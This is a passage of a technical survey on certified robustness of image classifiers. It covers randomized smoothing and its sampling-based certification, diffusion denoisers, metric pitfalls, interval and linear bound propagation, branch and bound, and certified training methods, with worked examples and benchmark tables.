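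For linear classifiers, the certified radius equals the true distance to the nearest error. In the first section's example, the classifier has weights (3, −4) and gives the input a score of 1.4, so the input lies at an L2 distance of 1.4/5 = 0.28 from the decision boundary. With σ = 0.5, the correct class gets Φ(0.28/0.5), or 71 percent, of the votes, and the theorem gives a radius of 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.28. Any other σ gives the same radius, and smoothing doesn't change the predictions of a two-class linear classifier.

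For other networks, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true one. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier that takes a single number as input. With σ = 1, one version labels everything between −0.61 and 0.61 as B and everything else as A. At 0, class A gets 54 percent of the votes, so the certified radius is only about 0.1. But moving away from 0 in either direction reduces B's share of the votes, so g returns A everywhere and no change of any size can alter its answer. A small certified radius is therefore not evidence that a slightly larger change would alter the answer.

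### Certifying and predicting from samples

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so the evaluator estimates them by sampling. The procedure, which Cohen and colleagues call CERTIFY, runs as follows:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies of x, usually 100, and take the most frequent class as a guess at the winner.
2. Run f on n fresh noisy copies, often 100,000, and count the votes k for that class.
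3. From k and n, compute a lower confidence bound on the class's true share. The bound exceeds the true share with probability at most α, the failure probability.
4. If the bound is above ½, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The fresh samples matter because a class that wins a small sample was probably lucky, and reusing those votes would overstate its share. A wrong guess in the first step usually leads to an abstention, since a class with less than half of the true vote rarely gets a bound above ½. The last step treats all the remaining votes as going to a single rival. Cohen and colleagues found that this is roughly what happens with real networks.

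Suppose σ = 0.5, α = 0.001, and the classifier assigns 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies to the same class. The observed share is 0.99 and the lower confidence bound is about 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) ≈ 2.29, the certified radius is about 1.145. If the true share were known to be 0.99, the radius would be 1.163, so with this many samples, estimating the share reduces the radius only slightly. With 990 of 1,000 copies assigned to that class, the bound would drop to 0.976 and the radius to 0.99.

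The number of samples limits the radius that CERTIFY can return, even when all n noisy copies of an image get the same label. In that case the lower confidence bound is α^(1/n), which is 0.99993 for 100,000 samples and α = 0.001. The largest possible radius is then about 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5. This cap rises slowly with the number of samples, from 3.2σ for 10,000 to about 4.35σ for a million. It applies even to a classifier that always returns the same label and is therefore robust at every distance.

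Requiring a bound above ½ is restrictive when heavy noise scatters the votes over many classes. If the top class has 45 percent and the runner-up 20 percent, CERTIFY abstains, although the full formula with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.18. Using that formula requires confidence bounds that hold for all the classes at once. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample showing that α can't validly be split between the top two classes only, as some earlier work did. Splitting it over all 1,000 ImageNet classes is valid but makes every bound looser. The paper's method uses the first batch of samples to put the unlikely classes into one group, then divides α among the few groups that remain.

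A deployed system needs only the label. Cohen and colleagues provide a procedure for this called PREDICT, which takes less computation than certifying a radius. It labels n noisy copies of the input and compares the two most frequent classes. PREDICT returns the more frequent class if a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven with probability at most α, and otherwise it abstains. With 100 samples and α = 0.001, the leading class needs at least 67 of the samples if all 100 fall in these two classes. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, PREDICT abstained on 12 percent of the images with 100 samples and on 1 percent with 10,000. Most of the abstentions with 100 samples were on images that g would have labelled wrongly.

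The certificate covers g, but the system runs PREDICT. Near the edge of the certified ball, the vote may be almost tied, so an attacker who can't change g's label may still be able to make PREDICT abstain. The proof also gives a lower bound on the winner's share of the vote at smaller distances. In the example with radius 1.145, that share is at least 80 percent at every distance up to about 0.72, which is enough for PREDICT to almost always answer, even with 100 samples.

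### Failure probabilities over a whole test set

The failure probability α applies to each certificate separately, so an evaluator who certifies 10,000 images with α = 0.001 should expect up to 10 false certificates. The actual number is probably lower, because a certificate based on an overestimated vote share can still be correct if g is more robust than its true vote share guarantees. Still, certified accuracy is now only approximately a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

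Cohen and colleagues derive a correction that subtracts α and an allowance for chance from the measured score. If CERTIFY certifies 43 percent of 10,000 images at some radius, the corrected score is 42.8 percent, with 99.9 percent confidence. For a score of 49 percent on 500 images, the corrected score is 48.0 percent. They consider the difference negligible and report uncorrected scores, as later papers generally do.

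*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a deterministic alternative, argues that any chance of a false certificate rules smoothing out for security-critical uses, and that lowering the chance takes far more samples. The second point is weaker, because an evaluator can lower the chance without more samples by accepting a slightly smaller radius. To be 99.9 percent sure that all 10,000 certificates are valid together, an evaluator can set α to one in ten million for each image. With the same 100,000 samples, the radius in the worked example then falls only from 1.145 to 1.133, and the cap for a unanimous vote falls from 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

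### From 2019 to diffusion denoisers

In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence that anyone had made work on full-size ImageNet photographs. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 of them with a ResNet-50, a standard medium-sized network. Accuracy at radius 0 is the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unaltered images.

| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
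| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

The sudden zeros come from the cap of 3.8σ. An L2 radius of 1.0 is small for a photograph of this size. It allows changing 1,000 pixels by 8 each on the 0–255 scale, or 100 pixels by 25 each.

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier recognizes noisy images. Ordinary training doesn't include such images, so Cohen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the training images. Salman and colleagues introduced SmoothAdv, which also attacks the smoothed classifier during training and trains the base classifier on the resulting images. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) compares the two training methods on ImageNet. At σ = 0.5, SmoothAdv raised certified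 accuracy at radius 1.0 from 37.2 to 43.3 percent but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 57.2 to 53.6 percent.

Another approach removes the noise before classifying. A denoiser followed by a classifier is itself a base classifier, so the theorem applies to the pair unchanged. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues proposed using a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures step by step, as the denoiser. They find the step whose noise level matches σ, use the model to predict the noise in the image, and subtract it all at once. The denoised image then goes to an ordinary classifier, which needs no training on noisy images.

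The denoiser's output can differ enough from a real photograph to mislead the classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, adapt adversarial training to this problem. They search for the noise whose denoised image most increases the classifier's loss, and fine-tune the classifier on those images. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, with the best noise level for each radius.

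| Base classifier | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noise (2019) | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| SmoothAdv | 56% | 43% | 37% | 27% | 20% |
| Diffusion denoiser, ordinary classifier | 62% | 54% | 40% | 30% | 13% |
| The same, fine-tuned on denoised images | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% | 22% |
| The same, fine-tuned on the worst denoised images | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

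The three diffusion rows come from tests on 100 images, so each figure has a margin of error of up to about 10 points. The rise since 2019 is much larger than that, but the step from 68 to 74 percent is a difference of six images. The diffusion systems also use much larger networks, including a denoiser with 552 million parameters, so better methods are not the only reason for the gain.

Denoising in many steps instead of one helps mainly when the noise is heavy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu et al., 2025) steers a 20-step denoising process towards the input image and uses differential privacy to account for the information each step takes from the image. On 250 ImageNet images with σ = 2.0, this method certified 32.0 percent at some radius above zero, compared with 26.8 percent for the one-step method. At σ = 1.0, the one-step method certified slightly more, 62.0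 percent compared with 60.4 percent.

### Why the average certified radius misleads

Many papers on smoothing summarize a model by its average certified radius, which is the mean radius over all test images, counting any image not correctly classified as zero. Sun and colleagues prove that a useless classifier can make this average arbitrarily large. A classifier that always returns the same class gets a unanimous vote on every image, so only the number of samples limits its radius on images of that class.

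They compare such a classifier with a sensible one on a dataset with two equally common classes. The sensible classifier gets 90 percent of the votes right on every image. With σ = 1 and α = 0.001, the averages are:

| Samples per image | Always returns the same class | 90% of votes right on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the two classifiers changes twice as the number of samples grows, and beyond 200 samples the useless classifier is always ahead. It gets half the images wrong, but its average certified radius is 1.9 with 100,000 samples, while the sensible classifier's can never exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28.

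This happens because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply as the vote approaches unanimity. Raising an image's vote share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.76σ to its radius, which is more than it would gain from a rise from 0 to 0.76, even though that rise corrects a wrong answer. An image with less than half of the votes adds nothing to the average radius, so raising its share from 0.1 to 0.4 does not change the average.

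Sun and colleagues found that the leading training methods do worse on difficult images than plain noise training does. To take this to an extreme, they built a method that discards the hard training images, samples the easy ones more often and searches for noise that still fools the network on the easy ones. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, it reached an average certified radius of 0.760, the highest of any method they compared, against 0.562 for plain noise training. But its accuracy on unaltered images was 59.3 percent, compared with 68.7 percent for plain noise training. It also certified fewer images at radius 0.25, though at radius 1.5 it certified 29.0 percent, compared with 9.4 percent for plain noise training.

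The progress at large radii is therefore real, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, but the average hides the losses that came with it. Of ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that adapted the base model and claimed the best results so far, seven based the claim on the average alone. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at each radius, using the best noise level for that radius. To compare models across different numbers of samples, they recommend reporting the whole distribution of vote shares.

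### One noise level for every image

The 2019 table shows why a single noise level is a compromise. Low noise gives high accuracy at small radii but certifies nothing beyond the cap, while high noise certifies larger radii but loses accuracy at smaller ones. The best level also differs from image to image. Choosing it separately for each input is risky because the theorem compares votes at x and x + δ under the same noise, and it would not apply if an attacker's change could also switch the noise level.

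*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2026) proves that the certificate remains valid if the noise level is constant throughout the certified ball. To keep it constant, the method also smooths the choice of noise level. A first smoothed model picks a noise level from a short list and certifies a radius within which its pick cannot change. A second smoothed model then classifies the image at that level and certifies its own radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the method splits the failure probability equally between the models.

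The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet. Multiscale is an earlier method that also adapts the noise to the input. The two fixed-noise rows show results for an ordinary classifier with a diffusion denoiser.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed noise, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
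| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Dual smoothing scores higher than Multiscale at the middle radii, by 7 points at radius 1.0, and lower at 0 and 2.0. At every radius in the table, the better of the two fixed-noise models scores higher than dual smoothing, even though dual smoothing's classifier had extra fine-tuning. But a single dual smoothing system does reasonably well at all of these radii, so the designer doesn't have to decide beforehand which radius matters. In a CIFAR-10 test, certification with dual smoothing took 22.6 seconds per image, about 60 percent longer than the 14.1 seconds with fixed noise.

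### The price in computation and accuracy

CERTIFY with 100,000 samples runs the network about 13 times as often as AutoAttack does in its longest evaluation of an image. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a single graphics processor. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that the 50,000 validation images would take more than 1,500 hours at that rate. The extra computation continues after the evaluation, because PREDICT needs many passes for every input the system labels.

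Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean image in one pass. They then measure how much it tends to overestimate on held-out images, and subtract a fixed margin from its predictions. The share of test images that were classified correctly and certified at some positive radius was within 0.84 percentage points of the share from ordinary sampling with 10,000 passes. However, their main results allow a failure probability of 25 percent, compared with the usual 0.1 percent. The guarantee is also an average over inputs that resemble the held-out images, and an attacker's inputs may not resemble them. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) analytically calculates how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network near the input, and reports certification nearly ten times as fast as ordinary smoothing.

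Smoothing also reduces accuracy, as the one-number example shows. The base classifier labels 0 as B, but the smoothed classifier labels it A, because the interval of B is too narrow to win the vote even at its centre. An isolated interval survives smoothing only if it extends more than about 0.67σ to each side of its centre. In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) prove a general version for training with noise. Above a critical noise level, the network can no longer fit some labellings of the training data that it could otherwise fit exactly. They also found in experiments that smoothing is ineffective without noise in training, so designers can't avoid the loss by leaving the noise out.

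### L∞ changes in high dimension

Gaussian smoothing certifies an L2 ball, which in high dimension contains only a very small L∞ ball. Changing each of an input's d numbers by ε moves the input an L2 distance of ε√d, so an L2 radius of R covers L∞ changes of at most R/√d. For CIFAR-10, covering the usual L∞ radius of 8/255 requires an L2 radius of 1.74. The best models in the 2024 comparison by Sun and colleagues certify about 23 percent of the images at radius 1.75.

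An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so the usual test of 4/255 requires an L2 radius of about 6.1. With 100,000 samples, the radius is capped at 3.8σ, so σ must be at least 1.6 to reach 6.1, and at 1.6 the vote must be unanimous. At σ = 1.5, the best method that Shpilevskiy and colleagues tested could certify a radius above zero for fewer than half of the images.

Higher resolution allows a larger L2 radius, because an image with more pixels remains recognizable under heavier noise. Averaging each 4-by-4 block of pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so an image enlarged four times in each direction remains recognizable at four times the σ, and its L2 radius can be four times as large. But the L∞ radius is the L2 radius divided by √d, which also grows by a factor of four, so the L∞ radius does not change.

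Under Gaussian noise, the votes alone cannot certify an L∞ ball whose corners lie beyond R, because some base classifier with the same votes fails at those corners. A proof for such a ball has to use something besides the votes, such as the network's weights. Other noise distributions suit other norms. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, for example, uniform noise certified 59.4 percent of images at an L1 radius of 1.0.

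## Bound propagation, exact verification and certified training

Bound propagation uses a network's weights to calculate bounds on its outputs that hold at every point in the perturbation set, such as an L∞ ball. If the correct class has the highest score even in the worst case within those bounds, no perturbation in the set can cause a misclassification. The certificate applies to the original network, not a smoothed version, and has no failure probability.

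A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to show how the main methods work:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- margin = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

The margin is the right class's score minus the wrong class's, so a positive margin means a correct label. At the input (2, 1), h₁ is 3, h₂ is 1 and the margin is 1.5. Suppose ε = 0.5 in L∞, so x₁ ranges from 1.5 to 2.5 and x₂ from 0.5 to 1.5. Neither x₁ + x₂ nor x₁ − x₂ is negative anywhere in this square, so both units pass on their inputs unchanged and the margin simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.5. Its minimum over the square is 0.5, so the input is robust.

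### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes a lower and an upper limit for every unit through the network, one layer at a time. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. For a linear layer with weights W and constants b,

new centre = Wμ + b

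new radius = |W| r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU unit's output never falls as its input rises, so IBP simply applies the unit to both ends of the interval.

In the example, the two sums have centres 3 and 1, and each has radius 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Therefore h₁ lies between 2 and 4, and h₂ between 0 and 2. The smallest margin these bounds allow is 2 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.5, so IBP can't certify the input.

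That worst case is impossible, because h₁ equals 2 only when x₁ is 1.5, and h₂ equals 2 only when x₁ is 2.5. IBP loses this connection because it stores one interval per unit and allows every combination of values within the intervals. The errors accumulate from layer to layer. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found in *Certified Training* that most linear and convolutional layers in their networks made the intervals 10 to 100 times wider.

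IBP is attractive because it is fast, taking about as much computation as two forward passes. Gowal and colleagues also avoid some of the error by subtracting the class scores before bounding them. Suppose the right class's score is 2h₁ and the wrong class's is h₁ + h₂ + 0.5. Bounding them separately gives at least 4 for the right class and at most 6.5 for the wrong one, so the margin could be as low as −2.5. Subtracting first gives h₁ − h₂ − 0.5, which has a tighter lower bound of −0.5.

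### Linear relaxation

CROWN, a method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, bounds each unit by linear functions instead of constants. A ReLU unit that stays on or off throughout the perturbation set is already linear and adds no error. A unit is unstable if its input v ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, give the two lines that CROWN uses for it:

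- upper line: u(v − l)/(u − l)
- lower line: 0 if −l ≥ u, and v otherwise

CROWN then works backwards from the margin. It replaces each unit with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the unit's coefficient, until the expression contains only the inputs. The minimum of a linear expression over an L∞ ball is easy to calculate, as it was for the linear classifier in the first section.

At ε = 0.5, both units are always active, so x₁ cancels and CROWN gets the exact minimum of 0.5. At ε = 0.7, x₁ − x₂ can be anything from −0.4 to 2.4, so h₂ is unstable. Its upper line is 6/7 × (x₁ − x₂ + 0.4), and putting this line into the margin gives

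margin ≥ x₁/7 + 13x₂/7 − 0.843

The right-hand side is smallest at (1.3, 0.3), where it is −0.1. The true minimum is 0.1, so CROWN narrowly fails to certify a robust input. IBP's bound at this radius is −1.3.

### Branch and bound

A verifier can remove the remaining error by splitting the problem into cases. For ε = 0.7, it splits on whether h₂ is on or off. Where h₂ is on, the margin is 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. Where h₂ is off, the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 1.1. Both bounds are positive, so the input is safe.

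Branch and bound repeats this step as often as necessary. In the form that De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, describe, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin with a fast method such as CROWN. If it is positive, this case is safe.
2. Otherwise, run an attack. If it finds an error, stop, because the input is not robust.
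3. If neither step settles the case, choose an unstable ReLU unit and split the case in two, one with the unit on and one with it off.
4. Treat each new case in the same way. The input is certified once every case is safe.

The search must end because only linear problems remain once it has split every unstable unit, but the number of cases can double with each split.

| Method | Sound | Complete | Bound at ε = 0.5 | Bound at ε = 0.7 | Certifies the input for ε below |
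|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Yes | No | −0.5 | −1.3 | 0.375 |
| CROWN | Yes | No | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.667 |
| Branch and bound | Yes | Yes | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.75 |

The input in the example is robust for every ε below 0.75. A sound verifier never certifies a vulnerable input, and a complete one decides every input if it has enough time. In practice evaluators set a time limit, and Gowal and colleagues count inputs still undecided at that limit as errors.

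A complete verifier can also find errors that attacks miss. In one example, PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts failed to change a network's classification of a handwritten eight at ε = 0.1, but an exhaustive search found a perturbation that made the network classify it as a two.

### Training on an upper bound

Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of the lower bound that an attack gives. It calculates the loss from the lowest margins that a fast verifier allows, which gives the verified loss, and for every input

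loss under the attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ verified loss

For two classes, the cross-entropy is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)). In the example with ε = 0.5, an attack that finds the true minimum margin of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.474, while IBP's bound of −0.5 gives a verified loss of 0.974.

Training on the verified loss can make the bound tighter. Suppose that training adjusts only the weights on h₁ and h₂ in the margin, with a step size of 0.1. Both weights start at 1, and the h₂ term is subtracted. After one step the weights are about 1.12 and 0.88, and IBP's bound has risen from −0.5 to almost exactly zero. After two steps they are 1.22 and 0.78, and the bound is 0.40, so IBP can certify the input. The true minimum margin has also risen, to 1.17. The gap between the true minimum and the bound equals the weight on h₂, so it has shrunk from 1 to 0.78.

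Gowal and colleagues found the same adaptation in real networks, where training with a suitable loss and schedule made IBP's loose bounds tight. The adaptation lowers clean accuracy because the network makes less use of h₂, even if h₂ carries useful information about the image.

Training on the full perturbation set from the start is unstable. Gowal and colleagues therefore begin with ε = 0 and the ordinary loss, then gradually raise ε and give the verified loss up to half the weight. This raised the best certified accuracy from 21.78 to 32.04 percent on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and from 80.68 to 91.95 percent on handwritten digits at ε = 0.3.

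### Mixing the bound with an attack

IBP training makes networks easy to certify but costs a lot of clean accuracy. Most of the best recent methods therefore combine IBP with an attack. One of them is SABR (small adversarial bounding regions), by Müller and colleagues, which applies IBP to a small box near the most damaging point:

1. Run PGD over the full perturbation set.
2. Choose a box whose radius is a fraction λ of ε. Centre it as close to the attacked point as possible while keeping it inside the perturbation set.
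3. Propagate intervals through the network for this box alone, and train on the resulting loss.

In the example with λ = ½, an attack from the original input ends at (2, 0.5), so the box has centre (2, 0.75) and radius 0.25. IBP's bound for this box is 0, and the loss is 0.693. Halving the radius halved IBP's error, from 1 to 0.5. The benefit can be greater in deep networks. Müller and colleagues prove that if a layer's ReLU inputs tend to be negative, as they found in trained networks, the average width of the output intervals grows more than proportionally with the width of the input intervals.

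MTL-IBP, by De Palma and colleagues, simply averages the two losses:

MTL-IBP loss = α × verified loss + (1 − α) × loss under the attack

With α = ½, the example gives (0.974 + 0.474)/2 = 0.724. De Palma and colleagues also tried averaging the margins, which gives 0.693 here, and averaging the logarithms of the losses, which gives 0.680. Each of these methods, including SABR, has a setting that moves the loss continuously from the attack's value to the verified one. When De Palma and colleagues tuned that setting carefully, the methods performed similarly, so the exact formula seems to matter less than the ability to adjust the balance. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, the best α was between 0.001 and 0.01 at ε = 2/255 and about 0.5 at ε = 8/255.

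A mixed loss can fall below or above the worst-case loss, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound. Suppose an attack finds a loss of 0.1, the true worst case is 1, and the verified loss is 5. MTL-IBP gives 0.149 with α = 0.01 and 2.55 with α = 0.5. SABR's loss has the same limitation, because its box covers only part of the perturbation set and the worst point may lie elsewhere.

The finished network can still have valid certificates, because the proof does not use the training loss. The verifier bounds the margin over the whole perturbation set for the final weights, however they were obtained. Training only affects how often the verifier succeeds.

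De Palma and colleagues found no evidence on CIFAR-10 that a mixed loss works better for training when it is closer to the worst-case loss. They approximated the worst-case loss by running branch and bound for 15 seconds per wrong class, on only 100 validation images. The networks with the best balance of clean and worst-case loss had trained on overestimates of the worst-case loss at 2/255 and on underestimates at 8/255.

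### Why loose bounds often train better networks

Jovanović and colleagues found that tighter bounds trained worse networks, even though tighter bounds usually certify more images on a fixed network. They trained the same digit classifier with five kinds of bound and certified each network at ε = 0.3 with the bound used to train it. Each bound's tightness score is computed on an ordinarily trained network and is higher if the bound certifies more images across a range of radii.

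| Bound used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox and DeepZ are other linear relaxations, and CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the inner layers and CROWN for the output.

Tightness can't be harmful in itself. hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network, so it can certify every image that IBP can. The best network for hBox is therefore at least as good as the best one for IBP. The trouble must be that training fails to find it, and Jovanović and colleagues point to two reasons.

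Some tight bounds jump when a weight changes slightly. For a ReLU whose input v lies between l and u, for example, CROWN switches its lower line from 0 to v as soon as u exceeds −l. This causes a jump in the lower bound on ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x ranges from −1 to 1 and w is a learnable weight. For w just below 0, CROWN's bound is 1, which is exact. For w just above 0, it drops to almost 0, although the true minimum is still 1. IBP gives 1 on both sides. The gradient does not reflect such a jump, so a training step can cross it and reach weights from which the loss never recovers.

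Other bounds are continuous but respond very irregularly to the weights. As training moves the first layer's weights along a line, IBP's bound is piecewise linear. CROWN and DeepZ divide by u − l at every unstable unit, and later layers combine many of these fractions, so the resulting bounds are ratios of polynomials. For a network with three linear layers of 100 units each, their degree can reach 60,000. Such a function can have many local optima in which training gets stuck.

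Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the tighter bounds, but fixing one property often damaged another, and none of the modified bounds beat IBP.

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, kept the existing bounds but changed the optimization. They average the loss over small random changes to the network's weights, which smooths out jumps and narrow dips. Randomized smoothing instead adds noise to the input. On a small digit classifier at ε = 0.1, with ordinary gradients, IBP certified 91.23 percent and DeepPoly, which is mathematically equivalent to CROWN, certified 90.04 percent. With the smoothed loss, DeepPoly did better, certifying 91.53 percent to IBP's 87.02 percent.

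Much of that reversal comes from IBP getting worse, but a less computationally demanding form of smoothing gave clearer gains on larger networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a network with 1.25 million parameters reached 59.34 percent certified accuracy with DeepPoly and smoothing, compared with 56.36 percent for MTL-IBP. These results support the view that optimization is the main obstacle at small radii.

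At 8/255, however, plain IBP did best in their tests on the small network, with 25.72 percent versus 22.19 percent for smoothed DeepPoly. DeepPoly also required too much computation to use on the seven-layer network that most papers use. IBP therefore remains standard for training, even though evaluators rely on much tighter bounds to certify the finished network.

### Learning from a robust teacher

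Distillation trains a student network to match the probabilities that a teacher network gives to each class. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use it to replace the attack term in MTL-IBP. The teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the student. Their loss, AD-CERT, is

(1 − α) × KL(teacher on x ‖ student on x′) + α × IBP loss of the student

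where x is the original image and x′ is the image after an attack on the student. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. The student therefore learns to give an attacked image the probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one, while the IBP term keeps it certifiable.

Melis and colleagues prove that the KL term has the same gradient as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. This gives the student a finite target for the margin between its scores. If the teacher gives the right class 0.9 and the wrong class 0.1, the best margin is ln 9, or about 2.2. With ordinary labels, cross-entropy always falls as the margin grows, so training keeps increasing it. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother.

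The KL term is used in place of a lower bound on the worst-case loss, but it can exceed that loss. In the small network, the student has a margin of 0.5 at the attacked point, so it gives the right class a probability of 0.62. If the teacher gives that class 0.9, the KL term is 0.199, below the worst-case loss of 0.474. If the teacher gives it only 0.1, the term is 0.599, above the worst-case loss. As with MTL-IBP, this doesn't affect the validity of certificates for the trained student.

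On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT reached 65.08 percent certified accuracy and 79.21 percent clean accuracy. The reported figures for CC-DIST, an earlier method that trains the student to copy the teacher's internal features, were 64.60 percent certified and 81.55 percent clean. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-DIST themselves in a common setup, its certified accuracy was only 59.80 percent, but they used the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, so the comparison probably understates what CC-DIST can do.

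### How much progress survives better tuning

Uneven tuning is a problem well beyond AD-CERT and CC-DIST. Researchers usually tune a new method carefully, compare it with published results for older methods, and report a single network. But every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so the difference between two networks may only reflect different trade-offs. Kaulen and colleagues instead compared Pareto fronts. A method's Pareto front is the set of its networks for which no other network from that method is at least as good on both scores and better on one.

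IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all used the same seven-layer network and search budget. For each method and benchmark, an automated search tried 300 combinations of settings, including the learning rate, the training schedule, the training radius and the balance between losses. Fast incomplete verifiers scored the candidates. A complete verifier based on branch and bound then tested a selection of the best, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

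Researchers had undertuned the older methods in particular. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the original CROWN-IBP paper reported 71.52 percent clean and 53.97 percent certified accuracy, while the search found a network with 76.78 and 59.86 percent. A large part of the improvement came from a gradual transition from the clean loss to the verified loss, which Gowal and colleagues had used in 2018 but later researchers had dropped as unnecessary. Kaulen and colleagues found that restoring it was crucial for CROWN-IBP and also helped IBP.

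The table gives clean and certified accuracy for one network per method. Where Kaulen and colleagues list two networks for a method, it shows the one with the higher certified accuracy. Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, retuned | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
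| CROWN-IBP, retuned | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| SABR, retuned | 80.15% / 64.44% | 54.93% / 34.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

At the small radii, the methods that include an attack clearly outperform IBP and CROWN-IBP. SABR tends to do best when clean accuracy matters most, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy does.

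At 8/255, progress has stalled, and certified accuracy with these methods has risen by less than four points from 32.04 percent in 2018. The retuned version of IBP certifies as many images as its successors, and all four methods contribute networks to the combined Pareto front. The newer methods mainly offer a few more points of clean accuracy. SortNet, an architecture whose design limits how fast its outputs can change, does better at this radius, with 54.84 percent clean and 40.39 percent certified accuracy, but it is well behind at the smaller radii.

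AD-CERT's lead also looks smaller against the retuned results. Melis and colleagues compared it mostly with the figures in *CTBENCH*. On Tiny ImageNet, the best MTL-IBP network in *CTBENCH* had 27.73 percent certified accuracy, but the retuned network beats AD-CERT by about 2.5 points with almost the same clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT leads by about half a point at each radius. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to half a point as insignificant, because results for the same method vary by about that much across random seeds.

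Scores in this field are probably also too high because researchers commonly choose their settings by looking at the test images. De Palma and colleagues openly did this so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones. Kaulen and colleagues did the same for their main results, but they also repeated the CIFAR-10 search using a fifth of the training images to choose the settings. At 2/255, the networks from the repeated search always did worse on the test images than those chosen on the test images, and at 8/255 they almost always did. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these methods work on new images, though part of the gap may come from having fewer images to train on. The certificates remain valid for the images tested, but a verifier could likely certify a smaller share of new images.

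### The cost of verification

Training and bounding take little computation compared with determining whether the network is robust on every image. The next table gives the hours Kaulen and colleagues needed for complete verification, with one GPU per experiment.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 226 | 494 | 408 |
| CROWN-IBP | 752 | 202 | 210 |
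| SABR | 1,590 | 518 | 888 |
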